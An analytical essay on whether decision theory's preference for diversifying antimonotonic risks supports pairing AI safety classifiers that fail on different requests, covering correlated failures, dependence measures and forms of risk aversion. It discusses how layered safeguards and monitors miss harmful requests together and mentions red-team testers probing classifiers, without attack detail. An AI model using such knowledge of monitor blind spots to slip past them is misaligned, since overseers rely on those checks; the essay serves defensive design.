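# Whether a preference for diversifying across antimonotonic risks justifies using AI systems that fail on different cases as backups

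## The argument for choosing AI systems that fail on different cases

A company that runs a chatbot might screen incoming requests with a classifier, a separate AI model that sorts harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifier catches most harmful requests but misses some, so the company decides to add a second one. A harmful request will then get through only if both classifiers miss it. The company has three candidates. The first is a near copy of the present classifier, from the same maker and trained on much the same data. The second is an unrelated model from a different maker. The third is a model that is reliable where the present classifier is weak.

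Choosing a backup AI system that fails on different cases from the main one is appealing, and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, seems to support it. Decision theorists have long linked a preference for spreading risks to a dislike of risk, and some have specifically studied risks that offset each other. Whether their reasoning carries over from investments to AI safeguards depends on several steps that are easy to confuse with one another.

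Companies face versions of this choice now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly deploy systems that combine safety-trained models with monitors, including filters on requests and answers. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

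### Safeguards, backups and correlated failures

A safeguard is any component meant to stop a harm, such as a filter on requests or a human reviewer. A backup is a second safeguard that can act on what the first one missed. Not every second detector is a backup. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two detectors. A probe scans every conversation by reading the chatbot's internal activations, which takes little compute, and sends about 5.5% of conversations to a classifier that uses more compute. The classifier receives only the conversations that the probe flags, so it cannot catch the probe's misses. Its main use is to keep the probe's false alarms from turning into refusals.

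The usual argument for a backup is that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that this reasoning depends on the safeguards failing on different inputs. Two safeguards have correlated failures when they fail together more often than their individual failure rates would predict by chance. Engineers call an especially bad version of this common cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several components. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a chapter of a risk textbook, gives vibration and poor maintenance as typical causes and notes that the affected components are usually identical, which is a reason to scrutinize a backup that is nearly a copy of the main system.

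Correlation between failures can greatly increase the chance that every safety technique fails at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is still 0.1, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

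Some invented figures make the company's choice definite. Sort harmful requests into 100 kinds, all equally common. The present classifier misses 10 of them, all involving long documents. Each candidate also misses 10 kinds, so none is better than another on its own. They differ in which kinds they miss:

| Second classifier | Kinds it misses | Kinds that both classifiers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Near copy | the same 10 kinds of long document | 10 |
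| Unrelated model | 10 scattered kinds | 1 |
| Complementary model | 10 kinds of very short message | 0 |

The 1 in the middle row is the overlap expected by chance, since a tenth of the unrelated model's 10 misses should fall among the present classifier's 10. Real models from different makers may share more misses. The figures also leave out the drawbacks of a second classifier, which uses computing power and blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of classifiers required 23.7% more computing and led to a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless queries.

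### States, risks and expected utility

In decision theory, a state is a way the world might turn out that the chooser does not control. In the example, the state is the kind of harmful request that arrives next. A risk is a payoff that depends on the state. If each harmful request that gets through costs the company $50,000, relying on the present classifier alone is a risk that loses nothing in 90 states and $50,000 in the other 10.

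A probability distribution lists each possible payoff and its probability, which here is 0.9 for no loss and 0.1 for a loss of $50,000. It does not show which states produce the loss. Taken individually, the present classifier and all three candidates have the same distribution, so a company that tested each model separately and compared the miss rates could not tell the candidates apart.

The expected value of a risk is the average of its payoffs, weighted by probability. For the present classifier alone, it is 0.1 × −$50,000, or −$5,000 per harmful request. Adding the near copy leaves it at −$5,000, adding the unrelated model raises it to −$500, and adding the complementary model raises it to zero.

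Expected value treats one loss of $50,000 as exactly as bad as ten losses of $5,000. A company that a single large loss could ruin will consider the single loss worse, and expected utility can represent that preference. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the chooser prefers it, and the expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Carrying it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the order of the outcomes is the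 same, but leaving it has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, which a ranking of the outcomes does not include.

Suppose a company assigns a utility of −1 to losing $5,000 and −20 to losing $50,000. A certain loss of $5,000 has a utility of −1, while a one-in-ten chance of losing $50,000 has an expected utility of −2, though the expected value of both is −$5,000. The company would rather pay the certain sum, as people do when they buy insurance, and decision theorists would call it risk averse.

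Screening differs from the umbrella case because the company's choice of classifiers can change the probabilities of the states. Packing an umbrella does not affect the chance of rain, but people who send harmful requests may change what they send once they learn which classifiers they face. Expected utility can handle this, since it weights each outcome by its probability given the act. However, the hundred kinds of request may not stay equally common after the company chooses.

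### The premises

In these terms, the case for the complementary model runs as follows.

1. A sensible deployer prefers to diversify across antimonotonic risks.
2. Adding a second safeguard is diversification of that kind.
3. Deployers can find and recognise AI systems whose failures are antimonotonic, or at least negatively dependent.
4. The deploying organisation has a preference of the kind the theory describes.
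5. So it should deploy such systems.

Two risks are antimonotonic when they never move in the same direction from one state to another. The present classifier and the complementary model are antimonotonic because no change of state helps or hurts both. For example, going from a long document to a very short message can eliminate a loss for one and create a loss for the other. Negative dependence is a weaker condition, which requires only that failures coincide less often than they would if they were independent.

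This argument is a reconstruction that applies results from decision theory to the deployment of AI systems. Premises 1 and 4 draw on *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes* (He, Liu and Wang, 2026), which takes its examples from hedging, insurance and investment portfolios and does not discuss AI safeguards. Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion without a theory of preferences. They argue that an AI safety technique is disproportionately valuable if its failures correlate little with those of other techniques, and that researchers should often prioritize it over a technique that fails less often but fails alongside the rest. They argue from the probability that several systems fail on the same case. The reconstructed argument starts instead from the deployer's attitude to risk. If it works, it gives the deployer a reason to prefer systems whose failures offset each other to systems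 whose failures are merely independent.

Premise 1 has everyday support. A mixture of two risks is a weighted average of their payoffs in each state, which is what an investor gets by splitting money between two assets. He and colleagues count someone as preferring diversification if, whenever two risks are equally desirable to that person, every mixture of them is at least as desirable as either. This is a demanding condition to impose on all pairs of risks. They argue that it is much more natural for antimonotonic pairs, because investors already combine payoffs that hedge each other and people already insure against losses. Calling this preference "sensible", as premise 1 does, goes slightly further than He and colleagues, who describe it as plausible and observable and then work out what it reveals about a person's attitude to risk. The section "How two failures can depend on each other"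 defines the forms of dependence that premises 1 and 3 rely on. "Weak risk aversion, strong risk aversion and preference for diversification" and "What preferring to mix antimonotonic risks does and does not imply" then test premise 1.

Premise 2 extends the argument from finance to screening. A backup resembles an insurance policy in that it helps when the first safeguard fails. But the investor with two assets receives the average of two payoffs, while the company with two classifiers avoids the loss whenever either one works. Expected value also already ranks the three candidates in the example, so it is unclear what an attitude to risk would add. "Dividing work between systems and using one to back up another" tests this premise.

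Premise 3 is that suitable AI systems exist and that a deployer can identify them. There is some encouraging evidence for the first part. Cunningham and colleagues ran several detectors, including a probe, on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to extract dangerous information from a model. The probe's scores correlated less with those of an external classifier (a separate language model that reads the conversation) than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and an external classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone, whereas pairing the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. Anthropic describes the probe and the external classifier as each appearing to detect things the other cannot. However, a lower correlation does not make failures antimonotonic, and in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of seven safeguards,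 the failures were not independent. The sections "Why separately built systems fail on the same cases" and "How often current AI models make the same mistakes" examine whether suitable pairs exist.

It is also hard to recognise a suitable pair. Alotaibi and Ahmed complain that developers who stack safeguards tend to argue from how different the mechanisms look, without measuring whether the failures differ. Published miss rates are of limited help, because two classifiers can miss equally many tasks but different ones. The company could not choose between its candidates by their distributions for the same reason. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents that operate computers, includes a test of guard models, which are classifiers trained to spot unsafe content. When given every step of a task to read, three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15.3% and 16.6% of the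 tasks, while Llama-Guard-3-8B, from another maker, flagged 27%. These rates cannot establish that the three Qwen3Guard models are near copies or that Llama-Guard-3-8B would be a useful complement to them. The section "Choosing safeguards when their joint failure rate is unknown" examines this half of the premise.

Premise 4 concerns who is choosing. The decision maker in He and colleagues' paper has a single, transitive ranking of risks, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The decision maker is also indifferent between any two risks with the same distribution. A company has a safety team, a product team and a board, which may rank the three candidates differently. The section "Whether an organisation has a single preference over risks" covers whether the company can be treated as the theory's decision maker.

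Even if a company's preference is consistent, it may be the wrong basis for deciding what the company should do. Much of the harm from a missed request may fall on people outside the company, who had no part in choosing the classifier. Staff may also become less careful once they know a second classifier is running, which would change the failure rates the choice relied on. "Who bears the loss and how people react to a second safeguard" therefore tests both the step from premise 4 to the conclusion and the assumption behind premise 2 that adding a safeguard does not weaken the first.

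## How two failures can depend on each other

Miss rates alone do not show how often two classifiers miss the same requests. Statisticians call the relationship between the classifiers' failures "dependence". The case for the complementary model relies on an extreme form of dependence called antimonotonicity.

### Comonotonic, antimonotonic, independent and exchangeable risks

Two risks X and Y are comonotonic if they never move in opposite directions from one state to another. He and colleagues express this as an inequality that must hold for every pair of states s and t, leaving aside pairs with probability zero:

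(X(s) − X(t)) × (Y(s) − Y(t)) ≥ 0

The product is negative only when one payoff rises and the other falls, so the inequality excludes exactly that case. These two risks are comonotonic:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 30 |

X rises from state 1 to state 2 while Y stays the same, which the definition allows. *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (Lauzier, Lin and Wang, 2023) gives an equivalent definition in which X and Y are both increasing functions of some third variable. An earthquake's magnitude is one such variable, since a stronger earthquake is worse for all the people and property in the area.

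For antimonotonic risks, which never move in the same direction, the same product is always zero or negative. Some authors write "anticomonotonic" or "counter-monotonic" instead. Reversing the order of Y's payoffs in the table above gives an example:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 30 | 5 | 5 |

Antimonotonic risks are far from unrelated. Anyone who learns that X paid 0 here can infer that Y paid 30. With independent risks, learning one payoff gives no information about the other, because the probability of any pair of payoffs is the product of their separate probabilities. In the next table the four states are equally likely, and Y has an even chance of paying 0 or 10 whatever X pays:

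| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Exchangeability is a kind of symmetry. The joint distribution of two risks lists every possible pair of payoffs with its probability, and the risks are exchangeable if swapping X and Y leaves that list unchanged. Here is an example with three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
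|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The possible pairs are (0, 10), (10, 0) and (20, 20), and swapping the two numbers in each pair gives the same list. The risks move in opposite directions between states 1 and 2 but rise together between states 1 and 3, so they are neither comonotonic nor antimonotonic. They are also dependent, because Y always pays 20 when X does.

Exchangeable risks have the same distribution, but two risks can have the same distribution without being exchangeable. If Y instead paid 10, 20 and 0 in the three states, its distribution would not change, but the pair (0, 10) would be possible and (10, 0) would not. He and colleagues note that two risks with the same distribution are exchangeable if they are comonotonic, independent or antimonotonic. Exchangeable risks can therefore tend to move together, move in opposite directions, or do neither.

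Principi, Wakker and Wang (2024) point out in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* that a constant payoff is both comonotonic and antimonotonic with every risk. One of the two differences in the product is always zero, so both inequalities hold. A backup classifier that misses every harmful request has a constant payoff, so it is antimonotonic with any classifier the company already has, even though it is useless. Antimonotonicity is therefore only worth seeking in a backup that also works reasonably often.

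### Systems that either fail or work

The definitions become simpler when each system has only two possible payoffs, a fixed loss if it fails and no loss if it works. Two such systems, A and B, have four possible outcomes:

| | B works | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | both work | only B fails |
| **A fails** | only A fails | both fail |

The two payoffs move in the same direction only between "both work" and "both fail". A and B are therefore antimonotonic exactly when at least one of those outcomes has probability zero. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) prove this in *Measuring Dependence between Events*. They also prove that A and B are comonotonic when "only A fails" or "only B fails" has probability zero, so that one system fails only when the other does too.

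For two systems that either fail or work, exchangeability requires only equal failure rates. The probability that only A fails is A's failure rate minus the probability that both fail, and the same holds for B. If their failure rates are equal, these two probabilities are equal too, so A and B are exchangeable however often they fail together.

Call the two failure rates p and q. The probability of joint failure cannot be larger than either of them. It also cannot be smaller than p + q − 1, because the probability that at least one system fails is p + q minus the probability of joint failure, and this cannot exceed 1. Together these limits give the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

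max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability of joint failure ≤ min(p, q)

Hoeffding published the general version of these bounds for pairs of random variables in 1940, and Fréchet did in 1951. Puccetti and Wang (2015) explain in their survey, *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, that antimonotonic pairs are the ones that reach the lower bound and comonotonic pairs the upper. Two systems that fail independently with probabilities p and q fail together with probability pq, which lies between the bounds.

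| Dependence | Joint failure when p = q = 0.05 | Joint failure when p = q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Antimonotonic | 0 | 0.2 |
| Independent | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| Comonotonic | 0.05 | 0.6 |

In the right-hand column, each system fails in 60% of cases, so both must fail together in at least 20%. The systems in the top row still count as antimonotonic because they never both work. Exactly one fails in 80% of cases, and both fail in the other 20%. A deployer who wants no joint failures needs antimonotonic systems whose failure rates add up to no more than 100%.

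Most safeguards would meet that condition on ordinary traffic but may not on the requests that matter most. A classifier that misses 5% of all harmful requests might miss 60% of those written by skilled attackers. If a second classifier also missed 60% of the skilled attackers' requests, at least a fifth of those requests would get past both, even if the two classifiers' failures overlapped as little as possible.

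*Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017) includes a proof that, for given failure rates, any joint distribution of two fail-or-work systems is a weighted average of the antimonotonic and comonotonic distributions. When p = q = 0.05, independence corresponds to a weight of 95% on the antimonotonic distribution and 5% on the comonotonic one, since independent systems both fail with probability 0.0025, which is 5% of 0.05. By this measure, two independent systems that rarely fail are close to antimonotonic.

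### Why anti-correlation is hard to see when failures are rare

Engineers often summarise dependence with a correlation coefficient. To calculate it for two systems, record a 1 each time a system fails and a 0 each time it works. These records are called failure indicators, and their correlation is:

(probability of joint failure − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Correlations in general range from −1 to 1, but most pairs of failure indicators cannot reach either end. Suppose both systems fail at the same rate p, which is at most one half. The lowest possible probability of joint failure is then 0, so the numerator is −p² and the denominator is p(1 − p). The lowest possible correlation is therefore −p/(1 − p), which is close to zero when failures are rare:

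| Failure rate of each system | Lowest possible correlation | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure if antimonotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.111 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.053 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.010 | 0.0001 | 0 |

When two systems each fail on 5% of cases, a correlation of −0.053 between their failures means they never fail together, and a correlation of 0 means they fail together as often as they would by chance. Someone reading the two coefficients would probably call both pairs of systems uncorrelated.

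Out of 10,000 harmful requests, two comonotonic classifiers with 5% miss rates would both miss 500, two independent ones would both miss 25, and two antimonotonic ones would both miss none. Moving from comonotonic to independent classifiers therefore prevents 475 joint misses, and moving to antimonotonic ones prevents the other 25. A company whose backup is a near copy of its main classifier could get most of this benefit by switching to an unrelated model. But if even one joint miss could be catastrophic, the last 25 are worth preventing too.

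Correlation can also understate positive dependence when the failure rates differ. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) gives the highest possible correlation for any two rates p and q, found by replacing the probability of joint failure in the formula with the smaller rate. For rates of 0.05 and 0.2, the maximum is about 0.46. That looks moderate, but at this correlation the less reliable system fails on every case that defeats the more reliable one, so it would be useless as a backup.

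Pohle and colleagues argue that correlation is the wrong measure of dependence between two events because it measures how close they are to being the same event, which also requires them to be equally likely. In one of their examples, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. The correlation between vaccination and recovery is 0.23, but Cole's coefficient, one of the measures they recommend, is 0.83.

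Cole's coefficient is the gap between the actual probability that both systems fail and the probability if they failed independently, divided by the largest gap in that direction possible given their failure rates. It equals −1 for every antimonotonic pair and 1 for every comonotonic pair. If the two failure rates add up to no more than 1, a negative coefficient gives the proportional reduction in joint failures relative to independence, so −0.5 means half as many joint failures. If each system in such a pair failed 5% of the time, their ordinary correlation would be about −0.026, so Cole's coefficient makes the negative dependence easier to see. Anyone using it must still estimate the probability of joint failure from tests.

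### More than two systems

Any number of systems can be comonotonic, whatever their failure rates, but a company with two antimonotonic classifiers may not be able to add a third that is antimonotonic with both.

The obstacle is clearest for risks whose payoffs vary continuously, so that no exact value has a positive probability. Three such risks cannot all be antimonotonic with one another. If X and Y are antimonotonic, and so are Y and Z, then X and Z both fall as Y rises, so X and Z rise and fall together. Puccetti and Wang trace this result to a 1959 paper by Dall'Aglio.

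Fail-or-work systems can avoid this problem because their payoffs stay the same across many states. Suppose one classifier misses only long documents, another only very short messages, and a third only requests in an unusual language, and that no input fits two of these descriptions. Going from a long document to a very short message raises the first classifier's payoff, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged, so no two payoffs move in the same direction.

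Backup systems can fail on entirely different cases only if their failure rates are low enough. Lauzier and colleagues restate a theorem that Dall'Aglio published in 1972. Applied to three or more systems that each sometimes fail and otherwise work, it shows that every pair can be antimonotonic only if at most one system fails in any state, or at most one works in any state. For at most one to fail, the failure rates must sum to no more than 1. Lottery tickets have the same structure, since only one of them can win. Cossette, Marceau and colleagues (2025) note in *Extremal negative dependence and the strongly Rayleigh property* that the other arrangement requires failure rates that sum to at least n − 1, where n is the number of systems. Rates that high make it useless to a deployer.

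If each system fails on 5% of cases, up to 20 systems could in principle be used without any two failing on the same case. At a failure rate of 40%, at most two could. Mutti and Semeraro (2025), in *Symmetric Bernoulli distributions and minimal dependence copulas*, observe that no group of more than two can be pairwise antimonotonic when every rate is exactly one half.

This condition is stricter than a company needs if harm follows only when every safeguard fails. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of request and three classifiers that each miss two. The first misses kinds 1 and 2, the second misses kinds 3 and 4, and the third misses kinds 5 and 1. The failure rates sum to 1.2, and the first and third classifiers both miss kind 1, yet no request gets past all three. In general, n systems can avoid all failing on the same request as long as their failure rates sum to no more than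 n − 1.

Correlations have a similar limit. Suppose every pair among n systems has the same correlation, c. If each failure indicator is rescaled to have a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is n + n(n − 1)c. A variance cannot be negative, so c must be at least −1/(n − 1). This minimum is −0.5 for three systems and −0.25 for five, and it approaches zero as n grows.

Even this floor may be unreachable. *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (Huber and Marić, 2017) gives the example of three indicators that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variance argument would allow every pair to have a correlation of −0.4, but no such indicators exist. Each pair would match 30% of the time, so the average number of matching pairs would be 0.9. But at least two of the three indicators must always match, because there are only two possible values, so the average cannot be below 1.

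When failures are rare, the failure rate may limit how negative the correlation can be more than the number of systems does. Three systems that each fail 5% of the time cannot all have pairwise correlations below −0.053, although the floor based only on the number of systems is −0.5. The two limits are equal at 20 systems, where −1/(n − 1) is also about −0.053 and the failure rates sum to 1. With more than 20 systems, some joint failures are unavoidable.

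### Weaker forms of negative dependence

Antimonotonicity is the strongest form of negative dependence between two risks, and real systems may have a weaker form. Pohle and colleagues define two events as negatively dependent if the probability that both occur is at most the product of their individual probabilities, which includes independence as the borderline case. Two classifiers with 5% miss rates and a joint miss rate of 0.1% would qualify, since the joint rate would be 0.25% if they were independent. They would let through fewer requests than independent classifiers, but they would not be antimonotonic, because they sometimes both miss and sometimes both work.

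For larger groups, statisticians have several definitions of negative dependence. The weakest that Cossette and colleagues discuss requires only that no pair is positively correlated. Negative association is stronger. It requires that, for any two non-overlapping sets of systems, no quantity that rises with failures in one set has a positive covariance with a quantity that rises with failures in the other. For example, the number of failures among three systems could not be positively correlated with the number among two others. Lauzier and colleagues prove that pairwise antimonotonicity implies negative association. The converse does not hold, since independent systems are negatively associated but need not be pairwise antimonotonic.

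A low average correlation guarantees much less. Cossette and colleagues construct a group of three that has the lowest average correlation possible at its rates but still contains a positively correlated pair. Reading their example as three systems that each fail 40% of the time gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only system 1 fails | 0.2 |
| Only system 2 fails | 0.2 |
| Systems 1 and 2 both fail | 0.2 |
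| Only system 3 fails | 0.4 |

The average correlation across the three pairs is about −0.39, but systems 1 and 2 fail together with probability 0.2, compared with 0.16 if they were independent. A company that saw the low average and installed only systems 1 and 2 would have a worse pair than two independent systems with the same failure rates.

Knowing how strongly failures are correlated in every pair of systems may not be enough to tell how often the whole group fails at once. Suppose requests come in four equally common kinds, and each of three classifiers misses two kinds. If the first misses kinds 1 and 2, the second misses kinds 1 and 3, and the third misses kinds 1 and 4, every pair has a correlation of zero, and all three miss kind 1, which is a quarter of all requests. If the third misses kinds 2 and 3 instead, every pair still has a correlation of zero, but there is no request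 that all three miss.

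## Weak risk aversion, strong risk aversion and preference for diversification

According to Premise 1, a sensible deployer likes mixtures of antimonotonic risks. Decision theorists first studied the preference for mixtures of any risks, however the risks depend on each other, and compared it with two forms of risk aversion. A person is weakly risk averse if, for any risk, they like getting its expected value for certain at least as much as taking the risk. Such a person never strictly prefers a coin flip between $0 and $20 to a certain $10. Strong risk aversion also covers choices between uncertain options. A strongly risk-averse person likes a risk at least as much as any more spread-out risk with the same mean.

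### What "more spread out" means

In this table the four states are equally likely and both risks have a mean of $10:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Y differs from X only in states 2 and 3, where one payoff of 10 drops to 0 and the other rises to 20. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread because it moves probability from the middle to the ends without changing the mean. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that repeated spreads of this kind rank risks in the same way as two other definitions of "riskier". Under the first, Y is riskier than X if it has the same distribution as X with noise added. Here the noise is a coin flip that adds or subtracts 10 whenever X pays 10. Under the second, Y is riskier than X if everyone who maximises expected utility with a concave utility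 function likes X at least as much as Y. A utility function is concave if each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

The last definition is easy to check for this pair. If u is the utility function, the expected utility of X minus that of Y is

½ × [u(10) − ½u(0) − ½u(20)]

When u is concave, the step from $0 to $10 adds at least as much utility as the step from $10 to $20, so the bracket cannot be negative. X is then at least as high as Y in the concave order, which ranks one risk above another when every concave utility function gives it at least as much expected utility. Strong risk aversion means never preferring the lower-ranked risk. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in a comment also titled *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, found an error in how Rothschild and Stiglitz constructed the spreads, but correcting it changed none of the conclusions.

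The concave order does not rank every pair of risks with equal means, and it differs from ranking by variance. Suppose one gamble pays $11 with probability 0.9 and $1 otherwise, while a second pays $8 with probability 0.9 and $28 otherwise. Both have a mean of $10, but their variances are 9 and 36. Someone who needs $8 and has no use for more would choose the second, despite its higher variance, because it never pays less than $8. Someone who has a use for up to $11 but no more would choose the first. Both people have concave utility functions, so neither gamble is riskier than the other in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense.

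### Why expected utility merges the two forms

Under expected utility, anyone who is weakly risk averse is also strongly risk averse. The pair in the table shows why. Replacing a certain $10 with a coin flip between $0 and $20 lowers expected utility by u(10) − ½u(0) − ½u(20). Going from X to Y makes the same replacement, but only in the half of cases where X pays $10, so it lowers expected utility by half as much. The other states make no difference, because expected utility adds up the states separately. A person who dislikes the first change must therefore also dislike the second.

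An expected-utility maximiser is weakly risk averse over all gambles of this kind exactly when u is concave, and a concave u always respects the concave order, which is strong risk aversion. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2016) surveys this equivalence and adds that a preference for diversification is also equivalent to a concave u. An expected-utility maximiser with any one of these three attitudes therefore has the other two.

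### How dual utility separates them

In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari proposed dual utility, a rule that values money linearly and transforms the probabilities instead. Suppose a risk has possible payoffs z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ. Its value is

z₁ + (z₂ − z₁) × f(probability of at least z₂) + … + (zₙ − zₙ₋₁) × f(probability of at least zₙ)

The person counts the lowest payoff in full, since they are sure to get at least that much. They then weight each increase to the next payoff by f(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that next payoff. The function f rises continuously from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1, and if f(p) = p for every p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value.

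*From Sure to Strong Diversification* (Chateauneuf and Lakhnati, 2005) gives the conditions for each kind of risk aversion under this rule. A person is weakly risk averse if and only if f(p) is never greater than p, meaning they never overrate their chance of doing better. They are strongly risk averse if and only if f is convex, meaning its slope never falls as p rises. Every convex f with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 stays at or below p, but many functions stay below p without being convex.

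Take someone who treats a probability of 0.25 as 0.1, a probability of 0.5 as 0.45 and a probability of 0.75 as 0.6, with straight lines between these points. This person is weakly risk averse. They value a certain $10 at 10, and the risks in the table as follows:

- X: 10 × f(0.75) + 10 × f(0.25) = 6 + 1 = 7
- Y: 20 × f(0.5) = 9

So they prefer $10 for certain to either risk, but prefer Y to X even though Y is more spread out. Moving from Y to X raises the chance of getting at least $10 from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the chance of getting $20 from 0.5 to 0.25. This person treats the first change as a gain of 0.15 and the second as a loss of 0.35. With the convex function f(p) = p², the values would be 6.25 for X and 5 for Y, so they would prefer X.

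### Preference for diversification

Dekel (1989) introduced the preference for diversification in *Asset Demands Without the Independence Axiom* and stated it for any number of equally good risks. For two equally good risks X and Y, the case that He and colleagues use, it requires λX + (1 − λ)Y to be at least as good as either for every weight λ between 0 and 1.

Dekel proved that this preference implies strong risk aversion, even for people who do not maximise expected utility. The reason is that mixing can undo a spread. Let Z be a risk that pays 0, 20, 0 and 20 in the four states. It has the same distribution as Y, so anyone who cares only about distributions finds the two equally good:

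| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Z | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Half of each | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The mixture is X, so a person who prefers diversification must like X at least as much as Y. The weakly risk-averse person in the dual-utility example prefers Y to X.

Dekel also proved that the converse fails, since a strongly risk-averse person may refuse to diversify. James Tobin had called such investors "plungers" in the 1950s and doubted that they existed. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati give an example that is easy to follow with slightly simplified numbers. A person scores each gamble by adding its expected utility to a bonus that depends on its mean. Utility is 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 at payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 4, with straight lines between. The bonus rises faster and faster, from 0 at a mean of 1.5 to 0.05 at 1.75 and 0.25 at 2. The same coin decides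 both gambles:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Mean | Expected utility | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.05 | 1.175 |

This person is strongly risk averse, because a mean-preserving spread cannot raise expected utility and does not affect the bonus. They also always prefer more money to less. Yet they find the two gambles equally good and the mixture worse than both, because mixing gives up half the difference in means but most of the bonus.

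This person lacks a tolerance for randomising. Dekel proved that a strongly risk-averse person will diversify if, whenever they find two risks equally good, they are also content to let a coin decide which one they get. In each state, a mixture pays the average of the two risks' payoffs, while the coin flip pays one or the other, so the coin flip has the same mean and is at least as spread out. A strongly risk-averse person therefore finds the mixture at least as good as the coin flip, and if they tolerate randomising, they find the coin flip at least as good as either risk. The person in the table would object to the coin flip, which, like the mixture, lowers the mean to 1.75. Dekel showed with a further example that tolerance for randomising is not necessary for a preference for diversification.

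Plungers do not exist under dual utility. De Giorgi and Mahmoud report a result by John Quiggin that strong risk aversion and preference for diversification coincide in a wider family of rules that includes dual utility. Wakker (1990), in *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity*, explains why mixing appeals to a pessimist, who in Yaari's model has a convex f. In Wakker's example, one option is worth 17 in the first state and 13 in the second, and another is worth 1 and 7. Half of each is worth 9 and 10, so the gap between the states shrinks to 1. If the states are equally likely and f(0.5) = 0.25, the values of the two options are 14 and 2.5, which average 8.25, while the value of the mixture is 9.25. The mixture's value is higher than the average because the pessimist puts extra weight on the worse state, which mixing makes less bad.

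### Weaker preferences that match each form of risk aversion

Because Dekel's condition is stronger than risk aversion, Chateauneuf and Lakhnati looked for weaker conditions equivalent to weak and strong risk aversion. Weak risk aversion is equivalent to "preference for sure diversification". A person has this preference if, whenever a mixture of risks they consider equally good pays the same amount in every state, they like that certain amount at least as much as any of the risks.

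A preference for sure diversification implies weak risk aversion. Suppose a risk pays 0, 10 and 50 in three equally likely states. Shifting the payoffs along by one state, then two, produces two more risks with the same distribution. A third of each of the three risks pays 20 in every state, which is the mean of the original risk. So anyone who prefers sure diversification likes the mean at least as much as the risk. Conversely, suppose a weakly risk-averse person preferred each of several equally good risks to a sure amount made by combining them. The mean of each risk would then have to be higher than that amount, which is impossible because the amount is a weighted average of those means.

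Chateauneuf and Lakhnati note that the number of risks matters under dual utility, since a preference for riskless mixtures of only two risks requires f(p) + f(1 − p) ≤ 1, a weaker condition than f(p) ≤ p. Someone with f(0.1) = 0.15 and f(0.9) = 0.8, again with straight lines between the points, satisfies it. But this person values a 10% chance of $100 at $15, so they prefer it to its expected value of $10 for certain and are not weakly risk averse. People who buy both insurance and lottery tickets behave much like this.

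Strong risk aversion is equivalent to a preference for mixing any two risks with the same distribution, such as Y and Z. Dekel's condition also requires a preference for mixing risks that a person finds equally good but that have different distributions, such as the two gambles the plunger refused to mix.

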